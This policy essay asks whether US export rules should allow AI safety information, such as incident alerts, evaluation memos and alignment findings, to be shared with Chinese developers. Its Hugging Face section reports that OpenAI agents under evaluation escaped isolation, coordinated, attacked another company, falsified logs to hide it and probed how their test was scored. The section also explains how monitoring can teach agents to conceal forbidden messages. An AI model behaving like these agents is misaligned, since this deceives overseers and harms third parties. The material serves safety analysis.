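# Whether US export rules should include a dedicated exception for AI safety information

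## What US export rules cover today, and where safety information falls

Export controls are laws by which a government limits what goods, software and technical information may leave the country, and who may have them. In a law-review article on AI and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Cremean (2026) notes that these laws can also restrict services and money, and that they cover transfers to foreign people as well as to foreign countries. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules for civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A company that wants to make a restricted export must apply to BIS for a license unless a license exception applies. A license exception is a standing permission to export without a license under stated conditions.

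Debate about the EAR and AI has mostly concerned chips, but the regulations also cover information, whether written, spoken or shown on a screen. An email to Shanghai or even a conversation in San Francisco can be an export. Companies that train advanced models learn about dangers that a rival in China might also need to understand. This information includes incident alerts, which report that a system caused serious harm, or nearly did, and how to avoid a repeat; evaluation protocols, which describe how to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour; and alignment findings, which explain why models act against their developers' intentions and how to detect or prevent it. One proposal is to add a safety exception to the EAR, a standing permission to send specified material of this kind to Chinese developers, meaning the companies and institutes in China that train advanced models. How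 much the exception would change depends on how much the rules block today, which is less than one might expect.

### The test in five steps

Whether information needs a licence depends on five things: whether it is subject to the EAR, how BIS classifies it, who receives it, how the recipient intends to use it, and, when the recipient is a foreigner already in the United States, whether sharing it counts as an export.

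Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world is subject to the EAR, with several exclusions. The most important is for published information. Under the August 2026 text in eCFR's *Published*, unclassified information falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript sent to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends it to become public once accepted. A safety researcher in Boston can therefore email such a draft to a co-author in Beijing without seeking BIS's approval. The exclusion does not cover certain encryption software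 or files that let a machine tool make a gun, but neither exception concerns AI.

A separate exclusion protects fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The researchers must intend to publish, but according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* it doesn't matter whether a journal accepts the paper. Once a company decides to keep a result to itself, that result is subject to the EAR. Research can keep the exclusion if it is reviewed before publication solely to protect a patent or to catch a sponsor's confidential information, or if the researchers voluntarily submit it to the US government for review.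 A developer's own review for dangerous content doesn't fit any of these cases well, so a finding that a lab withholds because it could help an attacker has probably lost the exclusion.

The EAR do not restrict publishing safety information to the whole world, but they may restrict sharing it confidentially with a single Chinese lab. This is awkward for safety work because much of what a developer would want to share in confidence would do harm or reveal trade secrets if published.

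Information is also not subject to the EAR if it isn't "technology", apart from an exception for anti-boycott rules that isn't relevant here. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits "technology" to what somebody needs to know to develop, make, run, install, service or repair an item. A bare report that a model attacked somebody's servers, or scored 40 percent on a test, hardly helps anyone develop or produce anything. A testing procedure is harder to classify, because BIS counts the testing of prototypes as part of development, and inspection, testing and quality assurance as part of production.

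If the information is technology, it needs a classification. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of numbered items that need a licence for some destinations. Anything subject to the EAR but not on that list is labelled EAR99 and needs a licence only where another part of the regulations imposes one. Even for listed items, controls on technology generally cover only what is "required", which BIS defines as the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that becomes subject to control at 400 MHz. Production methods that get a manufacturer to 399 MHz are not required technology, but the additional methods needed to reach 400 MHz are. An analyst can apply this test to AI only if there is a controlled AI item to which the technology relates.

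The most obvious control to consider is the one on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS introduced it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under classification number 4E091. Its provision on foreign-made weights was still in the regulations in April 2026. That provision covers weights trained abroad on certain US-controlled chips and computers, including versions fine-tuned later, and applies to every destination. But the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), republished by Mondaq. A safety exception for written material would not cover weights anyway, unless it allowed people to attach a model to a finding.

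The recipient matters because exports to organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence that exports to others might not. The requirement can cover everything subject to the EAR, in which case even EAR99 items need a licence, according to BIS's guidance on the list. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so entries are likely to last.

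At least two well-known Chinese developers are on the list. Zhipu, a Beijing company that trains large language models, was added in January 2025 with a string of affiliates because, according to the Federal Register notice, they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Base's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, a data aggregator entry and so a weaker source, last confirmed the listing in April 2026. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, was added in March 2025 for acquiring or trying to acquire US items in support of military modernisation. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), it had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. For both, BIS requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR and reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Neither notice names DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot,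 three other leading Chinese developers. They may still be listed today, since the committee can add a name at any time, so a sender would have to check each of them on the day of sending.

Ownership may soon complicate the check. In September 2025 BIS expanded the restrictions to cover foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed entities, individually or together. It suspended that expansion in November 2025, and under the April 2026 edition of the rules the suspension ends on 9 November 2026. Until then, a listed company's restrictions do not apply to a subsidiary that is not itself listed. After that, unless BIS extends the suspension, a sender will have to know who owns its Chinese counterpart.

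Some end uses require a licence even when the recipient is on no list. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* prohibits anyone from exporting anything subject to the EAR without a licence if they know it is meant, even in part, for military-intelligence use in China or one of several other countries. BIS has similar restrictions for certain supercomputers and some semiconductor manufacturing. The military-intelligence rule applies to EAR99 information, as does an Entity List entry that covers all items. A US company with reason to think its counterpart passes cyber test results to Chinese military intelligence therefore could not rely on the results' EAR99 classification to share them without a licence.

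Export rules also apply to sharing information within the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person there is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Letting someone read a document or talking it through with them counts as a release. BIS's *Deemed Exports* states that the rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status under immigration law.

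### One memo, three recipients

Suppose an evaluator at a US developer writes a memo on a new model. It describes the tasks she used to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, her elicitation methods (how she got the model to perform as well as it could), the scores, and the score at which the company would hold back a release. The company hasn't published the memo and doesn't plan to.

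So neither exclusion for open science applies. The scores alone are probably not technology. The passages on elicitation might be, because they tell a reader how to get more out of a model, so a cautious lawyer would treat the memo as subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown finds that before June 2026 the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A memo about how to test a model is further removed from controlled technology, and would probably be classified as EAR99. That could change if the memo included working attack code or, in a biological evaluation, laboratory instructions. The control list has categories for information security and for microorganisms and toxins, and labeling such material as safety information doesn't remove it from them.

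Now the evaluator sends the memo to a Chinese developer that is not on the Entity List. She needs no licence, because the memo is EAR99, the recipient is not restricted, and she knows of no military-intelligence use. In this case, a safety exception would give her only some peace of mind.

If she sends the same memo to Zhipu, the company needs a licence, and BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse. The memo's contents make almost no difference, because the requirement applies to everything subject to the EAR, whether it would prevent an accident or improve a product. The only way to avoid the requirement is to send something that isn't technology. A two-line warning that a certain kind of test environment let a model reach the open internet may well fall outside the EAR, even when it goes to a listed firm. A fuller account, with the technical detail the recipient would want to fix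 its own systems, is more likely to need a licence.

The remaining recipient is a colleague in California who is a Chinese citizen. If he has permanent residence, he is not a foreign person under the rules and can read the memo without a licence. If he is on a temporary work visa, showing him the memo is a deemed export to China. This usually requires no licence if the document is EAR99, for the same reason as with the unlisted firm. If the contents were on the control list and restricted for China, the company would need a licence before he opened the file.

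So a new exception would matter mainly for recipients on the Entity List and for restricted end uses, the cases where the government trusts the recipient least. It would also matter where the law is unclear, and I suspect this is the larger effect in practice.

A developer's lawyer has to judge whether test methods are technology, whether anything in a safety memo matches a list entry, and what the company "knows" about its counterpart. BIS is the only agency with authority to settle these questions. A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification, but under the regulations the company may not rely on either as a ruling that the material is subject to the EAR. A company that gains nothing commercially from sending the memo to China can easily avoid the risk by not sending it.

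### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

That doubt grew in the summer of 2026. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, about two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An is-informed letter tells one company that a named export needs a licence, without creating a new general rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions letters sent a year earlier to the chipmaker NVIDIA about products for China. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the Anthropic letter, reported that the company had to get a licence before any export of the models, including a deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

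Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers and the government to work together on new models, and Anthropic had shown officials the model before release. The reason officials changed their minds is disputed. Another US company had reported a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' full cyber abilities. Anthropic called this a narrow potential "jailbreak" and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research. He also cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

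Bracy stresses in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide, including Americans.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is the military-intelligence rule, which also lets BIS require a licence by letter where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, because the models can reportedly find and exploit unknown software flaws. But the military-intelligence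 rule lists particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

The idea that giving someone access to a model is an export is even more novel. A user of Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server that Anthropic controls. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks that power now. The Cato Institute cites a similar argument by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, that rules designed for discrete transfers between known parties are poorly suited to a system that answers anonymous users on demand. The government's legal argument is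 hard to assess because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, the government did not publish the order.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5, which was still in force at the end of June. By then Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it goes beyond what the statute allows. The suit was pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. A judgment for the company on that ground could undo the claim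 that access is an export, while a settlement or procedural dismissal would leave the claim unresolved.

### Safety information about a controlled model

The June directive's wording covers the models, not information about them, so the directive alone gives no reason to move a memo on Mythos 5's performance in a cyber evaluation out of EAR99. Its reasoning may reach further. If receiving a model's answers over the internet amounts to an export, then a file of recorded answers could count as one too, and evaluators routinely attach such transcripts to their reports. Mondaq's copy of the Mayer Brown analysis describes a broad reading, on which foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licences, and a narrower one, on which BIS is only concerned with offensive outputs. The narrower reading would cover a transcript with a working exploit but not a table of scores, which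 is roughly where a sensible line would fall. But nobody outside the government knows which reading BIS holds.

The effect on evaluators was more direct, because testing a model requires access to it. The requirement covered any foreign person, so it applied equally to safety researchers in London and Beijing. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers until the second letter restored their use of Mythos 5. A foreign evaluator who was not among the trusted partners would still have needed a licence. Keeping foreigners from logging in would not have been enough to avoid the requirement. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that deemed exports can arise when foreign employees or contractors reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Much evaluation work uses such tools. An exception that let a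 US developer send its evaluation protocol abroad would be of limited use if the recipient then needed a licence to run the protocol on the model.

The episode began when somebody found a weakness in a model's safeguards and reported it, as safety researchers want people to do. Within days, the developer had lost the use of its product. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the government for acting without published criteria and against a company with which it was already in conflict. Whatever the merits of the decision, a developer that saw this happen has a reason to keep similar findings from Washington as well as Beijing. A safety exception would address only secrecy toward Beijing.

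Hoefer distinguishes controls that depend on whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do from controls that depend on whether a sensitive capability is present at all. Future cases involving documents may depend on the same distinction. Under the first test, a US developer can defend sending a memo by showing that its Chinese counterpart already has the same methods. That defence fails under the second test, which would put most evaluation protocols for cyber or biological risks at risk of restriction because they deal with sensitive subjects.

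BIS could give all this a firmer legal basis by publishing a control. Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to restrict while it works out their permanent classification. The series covers technology as well as software, so BIS could control certain models and also the information for developing them. An evaluation memo with enough detail on elicitation might then move from EAR99 to the control list. Sending it to the unlisted Chinese firm, which probably requires no licence today, might then require one.

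## Who wants an exception, who opposes it, and what form it could take

Web searches found no published draft of a safety exception that covers China, but they did not systematically cover bills in Congress or think-tank papers, so one may exist. The closest are two requests from late 2025, both meant to help US companies test their own models with foreign specialists. There are also many calls for US and Chinese experts to talk about AI safety, but dialogue alone would not change the export rules.

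### The nearest proposals

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) made the more detailed request in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. It concerns tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators record the model's answers, and a record that explains how to produce ricin or the Nipah virus can be controlled technology. Many of the best evaluators are Canadian, British or European, so showing them the record in San Francisco can be a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing in weeks. A company can delay the model's release to wait for a licence, test with US citizens only, or risk breaking the law.

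Bloomfield and colleagues want clear guidance first, then a license exception in the EAR. They also want a matching exemption in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules on military technology. Approved organisations could then work with foreign specialists without waiting for a licence each time. In return, these organisations might have to screen staff, keep records for the government and submit to audits, and the specialists might have to come from "low-risk jurisdictions". The article does not mention China, which would almost certainly not count as low-risk.

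OpenAI had asked for much the same a few weeks earlier. In a letter to the White House science office, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), requested general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in safety work with "vetted personnel" on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive risks. He said BIS and the State Department could instead confirm that companies don't need such authorisations. He did not propose sharing anything with China, and much of the rest of the letter is about how the US can stay ahead of China.

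The conditions in these proposals would suit a safety exception fairly well, but the reasoning behind them would not. Both proposals depend on the claim that US companies need foreign experts to make US models safe. An exception for China would depend on the claim that Americans benefit when Chinese models are safe, and an official could easily accept one claim without the other. A license exception in the EAR also cannot release material that the State Department controls under the ITAR, which limits what BIS could achieve alone.

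### The case for sharing more

Researchers who favour wider exchange have mostly looked for subjects on which the US and China already agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyses 44 government and company documents line by line in their original languages and grades how far US and Chinese positions overlap. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major risk category except privacy. The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that features heavily in the US material.

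*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements about more extreme dangers. One is from a Chinese security standard that told AI providers to be cautious with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection can't show how common the concern is in either country.

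This is decent evidence that the two sides could have a useful conversation, but weaker evidence for an exception. Two governments can both want transparent, reliable systems without wanting their companies to swap unpublished test methods, and their officials can discuss transparency using public documents.

I am more persuaded by which organisations are listed. Zhipu signed the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. The chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed a 2024 statement with Western scientists warning of catastrophic or even existential risks from AI. BIS has since put both Zhipu and the academy on the Entity List. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) reported that the academy's listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. So the licence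 requirement falls on some of the Chinese organisations that have engaged most visibly with foreigners on safety. But signing a statement takes little effort, and it doesn't address BIS's complaint about their military work.

Some US AI companies also want dialogue, under certain conditions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, supported safety dialogue with Chinese experts and asked Washington to tighten chip controls. Anthropic hoped for a US lead of 12 to 24 months and argued that engagement works best when the US is far ahead. It expected that in a close race, companies would rush out models and governments would hesitate over safety rules for fear of falling behind.

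Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined the same two demands in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The last of his three steps is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted policymakers to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers). He urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

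A government can consistently restrict chips and share warnings, since chips add to what a developer can do and most warnings don't. Information that improves both safety and capability is harder to handle. In a follow-up published in November, Amodei asked for protection of confidential algorithmic information as well as model weights, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is an alignment finding, but it is also an algorithmic secret that improves the product. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argued that AI's risks depend heavily on how carefully its builders train it and how well they can look inside it. That applies to builders in Beijing too, which is a reason to want them to have good methods.

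Anthropic's own policies would complicate an exchange. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that it had barred firms from using its models if they are majority-owned from places like China, wherever they operate. A Chinese developer that received Anthropic's evaluation protocol therefore couldn't check it by running it on Claude.

It also isn't clear that missing information is what holds Chinese developers back. Anthropic reported that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for US reference models. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a motive to choose unflattering numbers. But if the figures are representative, they could support either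 side of the debate. An exception could help developers who lack good methods, but it would do little for those who have the methods and see no reason to use them. I think motivation is a large part of the problem, because the jailbreak was a common one.

A few people would go much further than an exception. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes that the United States and China jointly run the best AI research lab in the world. Both countries would then obtain transformative AI at the same time, which the commentary argues would preserve the balance of power and reduce the risk of war. Such a lab would share capability research, so an exception for safety information would cover very little of its work.

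### The case against

Opponents doubt that China would keep its side of any bargain. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his AI adviser in 2024, objected the same month that nobody could verify China's promises.

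This objection is much stronger against a pause than against an incident alert. If one side pauses and the other cheats, the honest side falls behind. But if a US developer warns a Chinese one that a certain test environment lets models escape, the recipient has its own reasons to fix the problem, so the sender doesn't need a promise. A developer sharing elicitation methods, however, would want an assurance that the recipient will use them only for testing, and I don't see how anyone outside the Chinese company could check. US officials already accuse Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" theft through distillation, according to NDTV, and an official who believes this will expect those firms to exploit a safety memo too.

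Some legislators would ban almost all AI exchange with China. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would bar US companies from AI research with Chinese ones and prohibit exports of AI technology to China. If Congress passed such a law, BIS could not use a license exception to restore joint safety research unless the law allowed one, because a regulation cannot override a statute.

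The Trump administration has been less strict in practice. It has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and has held back from putting firms on the Entity List for distillation. The H200 policy makes it harder to oppose an exception on the grounds that it would leak capabilities, because a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to approved Chinese customers can't easily object that a test memo might slightly improve Chinese models. The government can still object to particular recipients.

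### How it looks from Beijing

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, then gathered three researchers to make a similar case. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the eventual need for cooperation with China while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A state newspaper picked these critics, so their views are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think in general. Still, Xiang's description of Amodei's position is basically accurate.

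The Chinese government has also asked for much more than a safety exception limited to alerts, tests and alignment findings would allow. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wasil and Durgin quote, it called on countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms.

Suspicion could also make an exception less effective. A Chinese developer may reasonably wonder whether a competitor's warning is meant to slow it down. The sender could address this by including enough detail for the recipient to reproduce the fault, but more detail makes the message more likely to count as technology under the export rules and to leak capability.

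### Doing without an exception

Published information is already outside the EAR, so for many findings I think developers should simply publish instead of relying on an exception. An exception is only needed for material that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish but safe enough to give a Chinese developer, such as a fault that attackers could exploit before other developers fix it. There may not be much material like this.

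Another response is to leave the exchange to governments. The Center for American Progress lists five goals for talks with China, beginning with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. The incident channel announced in September 2026 could carry some of this information. A US company that reports a problem to its own government isn't exporting anything, and officials can then decide what to pass on.

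This works better for a short warning than for a method that engineers need to ask each other questions about. It also means the Chinese government receives the information before the Chinese developer does. And it depends on US companies being candid with Washington, when the June 2026 letters to Anthropic gave them some reason not to be.

### Five legal forms

The government could allow more direct sharing through at least five legal forms. BIS can create all of them without Congress, and the Export Control Reform Act frees it from the usual duty to invite public comment before a rule takes effect, so it can adopt or reverse any of them quickly. The speeds below are rough estimates, apart from the H200 example.

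| Form | Who can create it | How fast | How binding | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the EAR's scope | BIS by rule, or Congress by statute | Months for a rule, probably years for a statute | Removes the material from the EAR altogether | A new rule or statute |
| License exception | BIS by rule | Months | No licence needed if the sender meets the conditions | BIS can suspend it without notice |
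| Exemption from Entity List requirements | BIS by rule, or the listing committee for a single organisation | Months | Lifts the requirement that comes from the listing, but no others | A new rule or an amended listing |
| Favourable licence-review policy | BIS by rule | Under six weeks for H200 chips | The sender still needs a licence, and officials can refuse | A new rule, or simply more refusals |
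| Written guidance | BIS, without a rule | Days or weeks | Explains how BIS reads the rules but cannot waive them | BIS can withdraw it at any time |

An exclusion would give developers the most certainty, particularly if Congress wrote it into law, but it would give the government the least control, because BIS could no longer attach conditions or stop a transfer to Chinese military intelligence. BIS could instead exempt safety material only from the deemed export rule, which would help a Chinese citizen working in California but not a developer in Beijing. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally made this kind of exemption in its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on US business.

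A license exception can include conditions, but an ordinary one would not cover the recipients for whom it matters most. Exporters generally can't use license exceptions to export to a listed organisation unless its listing allows it, and the military-intelligence rule also bars the use of nearly all license exceptions. License exceptions can also be short-lived. BIS put one in the AI Diffusion Rule to let certain allies and partners receive advanced chips, then announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would rescind the whole rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

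An exemption from Entity List requirements would cover Zhipu and the Beijing Academy. BIS has a precedent in the exemptions the Biden administration made so that US companies could work with Chinese ones on technical standards. A general rule would also avoid amending listings one at a time, which takes a unanimous vote of the committee. Material on the Commerce Control List would still need a licence wherever that list requires one for China.

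The H200 decision shows how fast a review policy can change. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chips to approved customers in China, and BIS published the rule on 15 January. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but it also brought a good deal of paperwork. The Federal Register notice (2026) requires an outside laboratory to check every shipment and the applicant to list certain remote users. BIS could adopt case-by-case review for safety material too. A month's wait would make an incident alert useless, but it might be tolerable for a long research exchange, especially since BIS can issue licences that cover repeated transfers to named recipients over several years.

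Guidance is the easiest first step. BIS used it in May 2025 to tell industry when helping to train AI models might require a licence, as Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* describes. New guidance could state that test scores and plain descriptions of incidents are not technology, and that most evaluation memos are EAR99. That would remove much of the doubt about sending such material to unlisted Chinese developers. It would not help with sending a detailed memo to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, and the agencies that agreed to list the company would probably resist changing the list's rules to allow this.

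## Incident alerts: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test

Incident alerts seem like the easiest safety material to share, because they mostly describe what other developers should avoid. Whether they need an exception depends on how much detail an alert must contain to be useful. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test because the victim, the developer responsible and outside investigators all published accounts within seven weeks.

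### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face is a US company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide, including Chinese developers. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) broke into its systems. OpenAI had been running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

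METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August.

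So for four days after the attack became public, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried it out. No change to export rules could have led it to send an alert in that time. Hugging Face could have warned Chinese developers privately a little sooner, but its public notice reached all of them by the 16th.

### What an alert might have contained

The alert below is an invented example of what OpenAI might have written to other developers on 21 July. OpenAI may not have known everything in it by then.

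- **What happened:** Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that we were testing broke into another company's systems. We identified the agents as ours on 20 July and are still investigating.
- **Class of model:** Agents built on advanced general-purpose language models, with access to software tools.
- **Conditions that produced the behaviour:** A scored cybersecurity test with a very large number of agents running at once. We had intended to isolate them.
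- **Signs to look for:** Messages between agents that should have no contact, logs that disagree with independent records, and unusual attention to how the test is scored.
- **Interim precautions:** Pause large tests of this kind. Keep activity records where agents cannot change them, have staff check the isolation independently, and make sure that one person can stop every agent.
- **Steps to reproduce:** Not included. Contact our security team.

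In the table, a "listed" developer is one, such as Zhipu, whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR. The licence and capability columns are judgments, since BIS has not ruled on an alert like this.

| Field | When it became public | Would sending it need a licence? | Would it help build a stronger or more dangerous system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The break-in on 16 July; OpenAI's part on 20 July at the earliest | Probably not, even for a listed developer | No |
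| Class of model | Between 20 July and 26 August | Probably not | Barely, though it shows what such agents can do |
| Conditions | In outline by 26 August | Not in outline; the full configuration probably would for a listed developer | Somewhat, for anyone who wants to cause the behaviour |
| Signs | At least partly by 26 August | Not as plain description; detection software or annotated logs probably would for a listed developer | A little, because it shows what a monitor looks for |
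| Precautions | Mostly standard security advice, so never secret | Detailed instructions might for a listed developer | Hardly at all |
| Steps to reproduce | Perhaps never in full | Probably for a listed developer, and for any Chinese developer if they include controlled attack code | Yes, possibly a lot |

The row on precautions covers instructions for setting up a secure test environment. These fit BIS's definition of technology better than an account of a break-in does, because they help somebody install and run something. A US developer might therefore be free to tell Zhipu that OpenAI's agents had attacked somebody, but need a licence to explain in detail how to stop Zhipu's own agents from doing the same. That is hard to defend, because the precautions have the most safety value of any part of the alert and almost the least risk.

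The steps to reproduce the fault would let a recipient check whether its own tests have the same weakness, but they would also give it a tested way to make agents attack a real company. An existing license exception for cyber incidents may cover some of this material. Here, though, OpenAI could have left the steps out without making the warning much less useful. Hugging Face had already confirmed the attack in public, so even a suspicious recipient had little need to reproduce the fault. The case for sending more detail would be stronger after a near miss with no outside victim, because the recipient would have only the sender's word.

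The signs are harder to judge. A developer could use them to monitor its agents, but it could also, perhaps unintentionally, train agents that don't show them. If it penalises every agent caught sending forbidden messages, for example, its agents may learn to send them less visibly. That is a reason to describe the signs in general terms, which also makes a licence less likely to be needed.

### How many days an exception would have added

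An exception adds a day of warning only if, on that day, the sender knows something the public doesn't and the law prevents the sender from sharing it.

OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and published its technical report on 26 August. An exception could therefore have added at most 37 days of warning to an alert from OpenAI, and for most recipients it would have added none. An unlisted Chinese developer could probably have received every field of the alert except controlled attack code without a licence, though a cautious lawyer might still have held it back.

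For a listed developer, the benefit of an exception depends on the kind of information being shared. OpenAI could probably have described the incident and the class of model on 20 July without one. An exception could have let it share the full configuration, detection tools and detailed precautions up to 37 days sooner. But OpenAI also needed time to work out what had gone wrong. If that took two weeks, the maximum gain falls to 23 days.

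Applying for a licence would not have solved the problem. Even if OpenAI had applied on 21 July and BIS had taken only a month to answer, the answer would have come just five days before the reports, and BIS would probably have refused a licence for Zhipu.

It's also doubtful that export rules kept the details private until August. OpenAI was free to send the same alert to Anthropic or Google in July, since both are US companies. If it did, and left out Chinese developers only on legal advice, the rules delayed their warning by several weeks. If it told nobody, the delay came from the investigation or from OpenAI's caution, and an exception would not have shortened it. The most useful fact to establish about this incident is therefore whether US competitors received a private warning.

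The value of 37 days also depends on what the recipient is doing. A Chinese developer running hundreds of capable agents in late July would have wanted the warning at once, while one six months from running such tests could have waited for the public reports. It is hard to say which case applies to the leading Chinese developers. VOA reports that McGuire, the former official quoted earlier on deemed exports, told a panel that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

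### The Australian breach

The delay was apparently much longer in the Medicare case, named after Australia's public health insurance scheme. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Months seem to have passed before the government was told. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also mentions the breach, but neither it nor VOA gives the dates needed to calculate the delay.

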